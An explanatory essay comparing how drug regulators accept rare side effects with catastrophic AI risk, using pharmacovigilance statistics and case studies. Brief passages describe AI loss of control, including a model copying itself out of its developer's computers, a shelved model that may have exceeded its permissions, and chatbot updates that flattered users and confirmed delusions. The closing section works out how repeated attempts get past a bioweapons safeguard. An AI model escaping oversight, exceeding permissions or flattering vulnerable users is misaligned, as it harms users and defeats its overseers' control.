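# Rare Drug Side Effects and Single AI Catastrophes: Which Risk Criteria Fit?

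## What is being compared, and why does the comparison come up?

Drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell medicines that will seriously injure or kill a small number of the people who take them. They accept this when the benefits look large enough, and they keep watching for harm after sales begin. Since 2023, some researchers and organisations have proposed a similar approval system for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. But some of the harms people fear from these models differ from drug side effects because a single event could kill a great many people.

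In one hypothetical case, ten million people take a drug over a year, and it kills 1 in every 100,000 of them, so about 100 people die. In another, a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths from the disaster is also 100 a year, although in most years it would not happen.

That figure of 100 is the number of *expected deaths*, calculated by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding the results. The technology has only two possible tolls in a year, 1,000,000 and 0, so the calculation is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 + 0 × 0.9999 = 100.

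The word "expected" can mislead here, because only the drug kills about 100 people in a typical year. If one patient's reaction has no bearing on another's, the drug's yearly toll has a standard deviation of about 10 and will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 19 years out of 20. The technology kills either nobody or a million people in any given year, and the standard deviation of its yearly toll is about 10,000. The chance that it kills nobody in fifty years is 99.5%.

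Safety regulators use two other measures that give different results for the drug and the technology. The first is *individual risk*, the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular person. A drug user's risk is 1 in 100,000. The risk from the technology depends on how many people the disaster could reach. If it would kill a million people at random in a country of 50 million, each resident's risk is 1/10,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 500,000 a year, a fifth of the drug user's risk. If the million victims would come at random from a world of 8 billion, each person's risk is 1 in 80 million. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would therefore rate the technology as much safer than the drug, and safer still if the same number of victims would come from a larger population.

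*Societal risk* is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. Regulators of chemical plants and similar hazards plot it on a graph called an F-N curve. The drug causes about 100 fatal events a year, each killing one person. The technology causes one fatal event every 10,000 years on average, killing a million people. Both cases have the same expected deaths, about 100 a year, because that measure combines the frequency of events and the deaths in each into one number.

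### The harms in question

The concern here is with *frontier AI*, a loose name for the most capable models at any given time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists four features these systems usually have: they serve general purposes, they cost a lot to develop, they have "dual-use" abilities that people could use for harm as well as good, and they pose risks to society as a whole. Policy writers also use the term *foundation models* for a broader class of models that can do many kinds of tasks and that other companies build products on. OpenAI's GPT-4, the standard example in 2023, was both a frontier model and a foundation model.

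Many of the harms these models cause resemble side effects. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) gives the example of a person who eats something poisonous or takes the wrong medicine because of a confident but false answer. The comparison with drugs is plausible for harms of this kind, because they happen to one user at a time in a very large population and somebody could in principle count them.

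The harms that resemble the million-death case fall under two headings. The first is *misuse*, in which a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute applies the term to harms ranging from harassment through large-scale cybercrime to biological threats. Only the most severe misuse, such as using a model to help make and release a dangerous pathogen, resembles the million-death case.

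*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the US Senate an example in 2023 when he suggested testing whether a model can copy itself and get out of its developer's computers. This would be like an escape from a genetics or chemistry laboratory, and it too could happen before a product launch. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, has pointed out that a stored model file does nothing by itself. He thinks the risk begins when a company runs the model, even if only to test it, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese article on one of his interviews.

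Hinton treats misuse and loss of control as completely different kinds of risk. In a 2025 interview transcribed by the Singju Post, he attributed most of the risks, and all of the short-term ones, to people misusing AI. The other risk is that a very intelligent system decides it doesn't need humans. Hinton said he talks mainly about this one because so many people doubt that it is real. He also said that nobody knows how large it is. Similar warnings come from inside the industry. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has publicly raised dangers including both AI-assisted bioweapons and the destruction of humanity by superintelligent AI.

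### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The comparison between AI and drug regulation reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and persistent critic of current AI methods. One senator asked each of them for two or three reforms in plain English. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Marcus listed first "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". He argued that somebody has to look at a product before a company introduces it to 100 million people. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the authority to recall them, and money for research into more trustworthy systems.

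Later in the hearing, Marcus described how the review would work. To get a licence, a company would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. Qualified outside scientists would then judge whether the company had dealt with enough of the problems. His example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model access the internet and source code. Marcus said it frightened him, and he thought an outside agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such software.

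Marcus's written answers to senators the following month, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), compare the process to clinical trials and tie the level of scrutiny to the size of the release. Small deployments for research might need little more than registration, while large ones would face examiners who could demand more data or further safeguards. Tying scrutiny to size suits drug-like harms, which grow with the number of users, better than it suits catastrophic misuse, where one user may be enough. The problems Marcus named for audits after release were bias and misinformation, including medical misinformation, which are harms spread across many people and occasions.

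At the hearing, Altman instead proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. When pressed for examples, he mentioned models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and models that could help create novel biological agents. Montgomery wanted existing regulators to control particular uses of AI, and did not want a new agency or rules for the technology itself.

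In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, published a much longer treatment. By then people often cited the FDA in discussions of AI oversight, and the institute counted 43 submissions to a single US government consultation that named it as an inspiration. The institute's researchers interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature. They used the FDA's regulation of Class III medical devices, its highest risk category, as their main model because they judged foundation models to be at least as complex as those devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous.

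The institute recommended that regulators require models to pass an approval gate before going on the market, with the burden of proof on the developer and an audit by a third party. It also recommended that developers notify regulators of large training runs in advance. After release, companies would disclose incidents and near misses, and regulators could compel them to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful. The paper considers what regulators might take from the FDA's approach, without trying to settle whether that approach is the best one for AI.

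On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026, Hinton joined the call for FDA-style approval of AI. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), published by the Chinese portal 凤凰网, reports his argument that nobody can simply develop a new drug and start selling it. The company has to convince the FDA, which he said costs around a billion dollars, and he thought AI should face at least that requirement. Shortly before the interview, OpenAI had shelved a new model because tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and kept within its permissions. This falls well short of loss of control as defined above, since the company noticed the problem and held the model back. Hinton guessed that things might be much worse within a year or two, but said this was speculation.

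According to 虎嗅网, he got the idea from a closed briefing for US senators that he had just attended, where he liked the idea of making AI companies prove safety before release. He does not want development to stop, and he compares regulation to a steering wheel more than a brake. He would let AI systems help test one another, but he would not let them decide what risks society should accept.

### What the proposals leave open

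These proposals mainly borrow the FDA's power to withhold approval. Carpenter and Ezell call this *approval regulation*, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. A law that requires a company to test its model and report the results, but gives no one the power to say no, would be a different system. In their view, comparisons between AI and drugs had mostly relied on "vague metaphors", which is forgivable early in a public debate but less so once legislators start drafting laws.

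The metaphor tends to leave out the standard that a product must meet to be approved. The FDA does not require that a drug never hurt anyone. In the definition that the Ada Lovelace Institute cites, safety is "a judgement of the acceptability of the risk" that a medical technology carries, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. People calling for an "FDA for AI" have said little about how much that should be. Marcus would have a company show that benefits outweigh harms, but he did not specify a level of harm that would rule out approval. Altman spoke of safety thresholds and of required percentages on particular questions, which are test scores and do not directly measure deaths. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged that defining the approval gate would take significant work in any jurisdiction. Hinton, in the reported remarks, wanted companies to convince a regulator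 that their products are safe, but did not say how safe they would have to be. Shibu (2026) raised the question of what it would take for a model to get a green light in the summary line of *He Helped Create Modern AI*, an article on Hinton's proposal for the magazine *Entrepreneur*.

The omission may not matter much for harms that affect one user at a time, since an AI regulator could start from what drug regulators already do and adjust it, but it matters a great deal for a catastrophe. Suppose that the drug and the technology in the opening example each save 1,000 lives a year. An agency that subtracts expected deaths from lives saved will find a net gain of 900 for each and approve both. That may be the right result, but an agency that copied the FDA's approval process without deciding how to treat a small chance of a million deaths would reach it without noticing that it had a choice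 to make.

People have also compared AI with nuclear power. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a reactor, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides who may have a licence and how the plant must be built. About six weeks after likening AI models to new medicines, Hinton warned of an AI "Chernobyl", as Kennedy reported. Regulators of reactors, chemical plants and aircraft have spent decades working on accidents that kill many people at once, and some have specified how unlikely such an accident must be before they will allow the activity. These limits are called *major-hazard criteria*.

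The two questions are therefore whether drug regulators' tolerance for rare harms also applies to a single catastrophe, and whether major-hazard criteria fit better when the hazard is an AI model.

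## How do drug regulators accept and catch rare serious harms?

FDA reviewers make a *benefit-risk assessment*, weighing what a drug does for patients with a particular disease against the harm it does them. No fixed number of deaths rules a drug out. *Guidance for Industry*, an FDA document, describes approval as depending on a "satisfactory balance of benefits and risks" when the drug is used according to its label, the official instructions on who should take it and how. Reviewers also consider how bad the disease is, which treatments patients already have, and whether doctors could reduce the risk with precautions such as regular blood tests. They don't normally combine these factors into a score, so the decision depends on their judgement.

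The same risk can therefore be acceptable in one drug and unacceptable in another. A medicine that killed 1 patient in 100 might still be worth approving for a cancer that kills most patients within a year, but no regulator would approve it for hay fever. The amount of safety evidence regulators need also varies. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline usually known as ICH E1, covers drugs that people take long-term for conditions that don't threaten their lives. It says regulators may need more safety data than usual when a drug's benefit is small, or when only a few of the people taking it will benefit, as with some preventive treatments for healthy people.

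Approval is also provisional in a sense. Within months, a much larger and more varied group of people may start taking the drug, and regulators expect to learn things about its safety that they could not have learned from the trials.

### The harms that trials miss

Companies choose the size of their trials mainly to show that a drug works. This takes far fewer patients than finding a rare harm, so a trial can miss rare harms.

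Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a proportion *p* of patients and that *n* patients take it in trials. Each patient has a probability of 1 − *p* of escaping. If one patient's reaction has no bearing on another's, the probability that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now suppose that the trials finish without a single case. The true rate could still be above zero, and statisticians conventionally take as its upper limit the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

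(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, if no event occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. The approximation is good for all but very small groups. For 100 patients, the rule gives 3% and the exact bound is 2.95%.

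ICH E1 uses the same reasoning without naming the rule. Regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed that 100 patients should take a long-term drug for at least a year before approval. According to the guideline, if none of them has a serious adverse reaction, there is reasonable assurance that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people are expected to take the drug in total, including those who take it only briefly. The rule then gives 3/1,500, so a harm that affects up to 1 patient in 500 could go unseen. A harm rarer than about 1 in 2,200 would more likely than not go unseen in a group that size.

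| True rate of the harm | Chance that 1,500 patients include no case | Patients needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 5% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 300,000 |

The last row is the drug from the opening example, which kills 100 of its ten million users a year. A company that ran the standard trials honestly would almost certainly see no deaths from it. ICH E1 acknowledges this limit and says companies are not expected, before approval, to characterise adverse events that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

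Actual trials are about as large as the guideline suggests. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) counted the people who had received at least one dose of each of the 200 new medicines that the European Union approved from 2000 to 2010. The median was 1,708 people for standard medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. By the rule of three, if a serious harm never appeared in groups of that size, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 570 for a standard medicine and 1 in 146 for an orphan medicine. Only 19 of the 200 had been given to more than 5,000 people before approval. An earlier British study found a median of 1,480 for medicines approved in the late 1980s, so trials had barely grown in two decades.

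The rule of three also describes a fairly easy case, in which nobody would suffer the harm without the drug and a single case would attract attention. But many drug harms look just like ordinary illnesses. Duijnhoven and colleagues give the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. A 2007 analysis of earlier trials found that about 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had heart attacks, and estimated that the drug multiplied the odds by 1.43. That is about 15 extra heart attacks per 10,000 patients, or 1 in 650. This harm is not especially rare, but a trial would need around 60,000 patients to detect it reliably, because most of the heart attacks in both groups would have other causes.

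The FDA restricted rosiglitazone and the European regulator suspended it. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions after a reanalysis of a large trial found no clear excess of heart attacks, so it is unclear how much harm there was to detect.

### From a report to a decision

*Pharmacovigilance* is the monitoring of medicines to detect, assess and prevent harms, chiefly after approval. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* (Alvaro, Müller and colleagues, 2025) traces the modern practice to thalidomide, a sedative and morning-sickness remedy used in more than 50 countries. It harmed an estimated 12,000 babies, about 40% of whom died. In a 1961 letter to *The Lancet*, the Australian obstetrician William McBride linked the drug to birth defects. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had judged the safety data inadequate and withheld approval.

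Much of the system still depends on somebody noticing something odd, as McBride did. A doctor, patient or manufacturer submits a *spontaneous report* of an adverse event, which is any medical harm to someone who has taken a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The reports go into large databases such as the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. Many of the events would have happened without the drug, so analysts look for combinations of drug and event that are reported more often than expected.

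They can't get a rate from the reports alone, because the database does not record how many people took the drug without trouble. *Disproportionality analysis* gets round this by comparing reports with other reports. Its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). To calculate it, an analyst takes the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular event and divides it by the same event's share of the reports on all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

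| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 499,000 | 500,000 |

PRR = (20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 500,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.002 = 10

If the new drug's reports had the usual mix of events, about two would mention liver failure, but 20 do. Evans, Waller and Davis described the method in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios* (2001). They considered a drug-event combination worth investigating when it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and it is about 150 in this example.

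The PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. If patients sent in another 1,000 reports about the new drug, all about nausea, liver failure would make up only 1% of the drug's reports and the PRR would fall to 5, although the danger to the liver would be unchanged. Publicity can raise the PRR, because doctors who have read about a possible liver problem are more likely to report one. Analysts therefore treat a high PRR as a reason to read the individual reports and look for better data.

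Spontaneous reports are particularly poor at revealing common illnesses that take years to develop. Few doctors would suspect a drug when an elderly patient with diabetes has a heart attack. Regulators can search health records for harms like these without waiting for anyone to become suspicious. Duijnhoven and colleagues describe two such projects, the FDA's Sentinel Initiative and the European EU-ADR project, which aimed to monitor anonymised records continuously. In a typical study, analysts compare how often people who have started a drug and similar patients on another treatment later receive the diagnosis in question. They know how many people took each drug, so they can calculate rates.

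The comparison can still mislead, because doctors choose drugs based on a patient's condition. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of insulin. Doctors often prescribe it in the later stages of diabetes, when patients already have a higher risk of a heart attack, so a careless analyst could conclude that insulin causes heart attacks. Statistical adjustment helps if the records contain the right information about each patient, but they often don't. Small effects are the hardest to trust, because an unmeasured difference between the groups could easily explain them.

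When the evidence of harm is convincing enough, regulators can act. The mildest response is to change the label, perhaps by adding a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. Regulators can also limit which patients receive the drug, require tests before and during treatment, or order the company to run another study. If none of this would make the balance of benefits and risks acceptable, they can suspend or withdraw the drug. Since 2005, European law has also provided for *risk management plans*, in which a company sets out what it doesn't yet know about a drug's safety and how it will find out. In the United States, a review that Duijnhoven and colleagues cite found that companies were often slow to start or finish studies after approval, and sometimes did not do them at all.

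### Missing reports and slow decisions

Most adverse reactions never reach the databases. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies for *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. For serious reactions, the median was still 95% in the hospital studies with separate figures.

If doctors underreported every drug and event equally, the PRR would stay the same, because all the counts in the table would shrink by the same proportion, but there would be fewer reports to analyse. If a reaction affected 1 patient in 10,000 and doctors reported 6% of cases, the database would gain about one report for every 167,000 people treated. Around 500,000 patients would have to be treated to produce the minimum of three reports that Evans and colleagues wanted.

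Decisions can take years as well. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson's *Post-Marketing Withdrawal of 462 Medicinal Products Because of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2016) covers six decades of withdrawals. The median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the period. That figure somewhat overstates the delay, since a first report often proves very little and regulators may have issued warnings in the meantime. Chemists synthesised aspirin in 1897, but according to Alvaro and colleagues, it took 39 years for anyone to recognise that it could cause stomach bleeding and another 20 for this to become widely known.

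*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three products were withdrawn. The figures support both the criticism that the FDA regularly approves drugs without knowing about important risks and the reply that it later finds those risks and can usually deal with them without a ban. However, they don't include harms that nobody has found yet.

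Regulators have sometimes moved much faster. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label mentioned the condition and health officials watched for it. By early July 1999 the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception. On 16 July the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors temporarily stop giving the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October, less than 14 months after it was licensed.

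The 15 reports did not establish how large the risk was. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) compared affected and unaffected infants and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Officials had acted before they had this estimate. That was easy to justify in the United States, where rotavirus put many children in hospital but killed few of them, but it is harder to justify for poor countries. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar et al., 2003) estimated that the virus killed about 440,000 young children a year, most of them in poor countries, and replacement vaccines did not begin to arrive until the mid-2000s. Their developers ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each, because they now had to look for a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000.

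### Natalizumab: a lethal risk that regulators accepted

Natalizumab (Tysabri) is far more dangerous than RotaShield was, but doctors still prescribe it for relapsing multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres. The drug blocks a molecule that immune cells use to enter the brain. This protects the brain from immune attack but also weakens its defence against the JC virus, which most adults carry without symptoms. In a few patients, the virus becomes active and destroys the cells that produce the insulation. The resulting brain infection, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), often kills or severely disables people and has no specific cure.

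The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004 based on one-year results from two large trials (Vivekanandan, Abubacker and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*). In February 2005, after two patients in one of the trials developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), the manufacturers withdrew the drug and stopped the ongoing trials. Two cases were enough because PML hardly ever occurs in people with working immune systems. Investigators then found a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease whose doctors had originally diagnosed a brain tumour.

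Larger trials would not have helped much at the time of approval, because the risk of PML grows with the length of treatment. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis* (Alroughani, Aref and colleagues, 2014) later reported a risk of 0.05 per 1,000 patients during the first 12 monthly infusions and above 2 per 1,000 after 36. At the first-year rate, a one-year trial of 3,000 patients would produce an average of 0.15 cases, so it would most likely find none.

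Natalizumab returned to the market in June 2006 with a prominent warning and only for use without other multiple sclerosis drugs. In the United States, patients could get it only through a restricted programme in which they, their doctors and the infusion clinics all had to enrol. The FDA knew by then that the drug could kill, and from the three trial cases it estimated the risk of PML at 1 case per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

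The argument for bringing natalizumab back was that it worked unusually well. In the main trial it cut relapses by 68% compared with a placebo, while older drugs had cut them by about a third in their own trials. Over two years, 29% of patients on the placebo and 17% of those on natalizumab became measurably more disabled. So for every 1,000 people treated, about 120 avoided getting worse, while an estimated one would get PML. Disability that worsens over two years is much less bad than a fatal brain infection, so these numbers alone can't show whether the benefit justified the risk, but they help explain why many patients wanted the choice.

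The risk turned out to be higher than the estimate. By May 2013 there had been 359 confirmed cases of PML among roughly 115,000 patients, a rate of about 3 per 1,000, just above the top of the original confidence interval. People in the trials had received an average of 18 monthly doses, but many patients had since been treated for much longer. Of those with PML, 83 had died, or about 1 death for every 1,400 people treated, some 70 times the risk from the drug in the opening example. Vivekanandan and colleagues give a later rate of 4.08 per 1,000. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) reports 3.43 per 1,000 as of February 2024, using the manufacturer's figures. Better selection of patients may explain the fall, though a larger share of patients who had started treatment recently could also lower the average.

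Doctors can select patients using a blood test that detects antibodies to the JC virus. Of the 139 people with PML who had given a suitable blood sample beforehand, 138 had tested positive, compared with a little over half of all multiple sclerosis patients. Glenn and colleagues cite an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 for people who test negative and 1 in 113, almost 90 times as high, for people with a high antibody level who have taken the drug for two to four years. According to Krajnc, Bsteh and colleagues (2022), in *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, earlier treatment with drugs that suppress the immune system raises the six-year risk for people with antibodies from 1.7% to 2.7%.

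If doctors had given natalizumab only to people without antibodies, there might have been four or five cases of PML by 2013 instead of 359, but more than half of the 115,000 patients would have gone without the drug. In practice, neurologists don't rule out the drug for everyone with antibodies. They repeat the blood test about every six months because some patients who test negative later test positive. They also scan the brains of higher-risk patients every few months, because patients whose PML is found before symptoms appear tend to do better. Giving the drug every six weeks instead of every four also seems to lower the risk without making it noticeably less effective.

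The balance has shifted again as other drugs have appeared. Glenn and colleagues note that ocrelizumab, a newer treatment, has similar benefits and a risk of PML that is orders of magnitude lower. A patient with aggressive disease and JC virus antibodies could reasonably have thought natalizumab worth the danger in 2006, but would find it much harder to justify today.

### Elevidys: deaths after a disputed approval

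Nobody seriously doubted that natalizumab worked, but regulators had less evidence that Elevidys did. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mainly affects boys, who gradually lose the use of their muscles and usually die young. The treatment is a single infusion of a harmless virus carrying a shortened version of the gene they need, so doctors cannot stop the drug if a patient reacts badly.

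The FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023 for boys aged four and five who could still walk. A year later it extended the approval to older patients and to those who could no longer walk (*Current and Emerging Therapeutic Strategies for the Treatment of Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*). By then the therapy had missed the main goal of its placebo-controlled trial, improved movement, although some secondary measures favoured it. According to the World Duchenne Organization's *Report of the multistakeholder drug development round table meeting*, the wider approval came after the director of the responsible FDA centre overruled the reviewers.

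In the first half of 2025, two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a therapy made by Sarepta Therapeutics. Both had gone into hospital within two months of the infusion. The FDA (2025) listed deaths of this kind as a possible safety signal in its review of adverse event reports for January to March. After the second death, in June, Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy for patients who could not walk. In July it briefly halted all shipments at the FDA's request, until the agency allowed patients who could walk to receive it again (Fierce Pharma, *Sarepta gets FDA's go-ahead to study immunosuppressive Elevidys regimen*).

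In November the FDA added a boxed warning about liver failure and withdrew approval for patients who cannot walk. Under the new label, patients should have weekly liver tests for at least three months and stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months. The agency also ordered Sarepta to follow about 200 treated patients for at least a year. The new label came about five months after the second death, which was quick compared with the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied.

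Elevidys remains on the market for patients aged four and over who can walk. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported sales of $98.1 million for the second quarter of 2026, down from $282 million a year earlier. The company hopes that giving patients sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, before and after the infusion will win back those it lost. It was enrolling about 25 patients who cannot walk in a trial of this approach and planned to have the main data in the second half of 2026 (Sarepta Therapeutics, *Sarepta Announces that Screening and Enrollment are Underway in ENDEAVOR Cohort 8*, 2026).

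None of the six patients in an earlier analysis developed liver failure after taking sirolimus, which investment analysts called supportive. Six patients are too few for the rule of three to be accurate, but the exact calculation behind it gives an upper bound of 39% on the true rate. If all 25 patients in the new trial also avoid liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. Doctors will learn more from the trial about acute liver injury in general, which is one of its main measures and is more common than liver failure.

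## Where does the drug framework fail for AI?

Two boys had died by the time Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could not walk. Stopping then was still worthwhile because each death involved a single patient, neither led to the other, and boys who had not yet had the infusion could still avoid the harm.

Regulators can tolerate rare drug harms because five conditions hold. The harms repeat, so analysts can count cases and estimate a rate. They strike patients largely independently, so the yearly toll stays close to its average. Each harm is bounded, in that a drug such as natalizumab can kill only the person who takes it. The cause does not search for weak points, as a burglar would. The regulator can also act before most of the damage happens.

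Drugs don't always meet these conditions. One contaminated batch can injure many patients at once, and thalidomide harmed thousands of babies before doctors understood the danger. But most drugs come close enough that a regulator can approve one, monitor its effects and reverse the decision if necessary.

### Chatbot users in crisis

Some AI harms also come close to fitting the drug framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% seem unusually attached to the chatbot, though these groups partly overlap. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two figures come to 560,000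 and 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that the number of users has since grown to more than one billion a week. If the shares have stayed the same, at least 700,000 people now show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.5 million show signs of suicidal planning. The shares may be different now, since OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

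These figures count people who were in distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it, much as drug regulators count adverse events whether or not the drug caused them. They also depend heavily on the detector's accuracy. Suppose 700 in every million users have symptoms, and a detector finds them all but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users. It will flag about 1,700 people per million, most of whom have no symptoms.

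Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked more directly at how a chatbot affects its users. They had a language model rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, about 1 in 1,300, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. At the higher rate, a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

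By the rule of three, about 4,000 representative conversations would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the severe cases. Testers could check that many before releasing a model. After release, they would have to search the conversations because complaints would be a poor guide. Someone who believes that a chatbot has uncovered a plot against them is unlikely to report it as a side effect. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this and related harms.

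It is harder to establish what the chatbot caused. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that people who are already becoming ill may turn to chatbots more. Analysts face the same difficulty with insulin and heart attacks, and it calls for similar studies. Olisaeloka and colleagues want developers to monitor chatbots after release and report adverse events, much as drug companies do.

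One user's delusion does not normally cause another's, but the drug framework still fits imperfectly here because a company can change the chatbot for everyone at once. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how a series of updates made ChatGPT act more like a friend and tell users that their ideas were brilliant. OpenAI did not see the scale of the problem at first because its investigators were looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations.

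A company can also fix a chatbot for everyone at once, which is much faster than recalling a drug. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its own standards. Clinicians who reviewed responses to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from an older model, GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

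Companies can monitor individual users too. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, which help the model recognise when a harmless-looking request may be dangerous. In difficult test cases spread over several conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system that lets adults name someone for the company to alert. Software flags a conversation about self-harm, and trained staff review it before ChatGPT notifies the contact. The aim is to complete the review within an hour. Like the regular brain scans for natalizumab patients, this monitoring is meant to catch trouble in one person early enough to limit it.

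Chatbot safeguards and monitoring don't always work. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that parents were not alerted when they should have been, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Most of the figures on how common these harms are come from the companies that sell the chatbots, and a drug regulator would not accept that. But drug regulators would recognise these problems, and more reviewers, outside access to data and better studies would all help.

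### An attacker who can keep trying

OpenAI has said that it may try similar methods for risks in biology and cybersecurity. A low average failure rate is much less reassuring in those areas, because the user may want the model's help to kill people.

Suppose that a safeguard against helping with biological weapons fails once in every 100,000 attempts. An attacker who makes one attempt will almost certainly get nowhere. But if the attacker makes 100,000 attempts and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

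1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%

The rule of three also applies to attacks on a safeguard. If the safeguard fails on average once in 100,000 attempts, an attacker needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting past it. A company would need the same number of patients to have a 95% chance of finding an equally rare drug reaction. Hardly any company could run a trial that large, but someone with a simple computer program could send that many requests.

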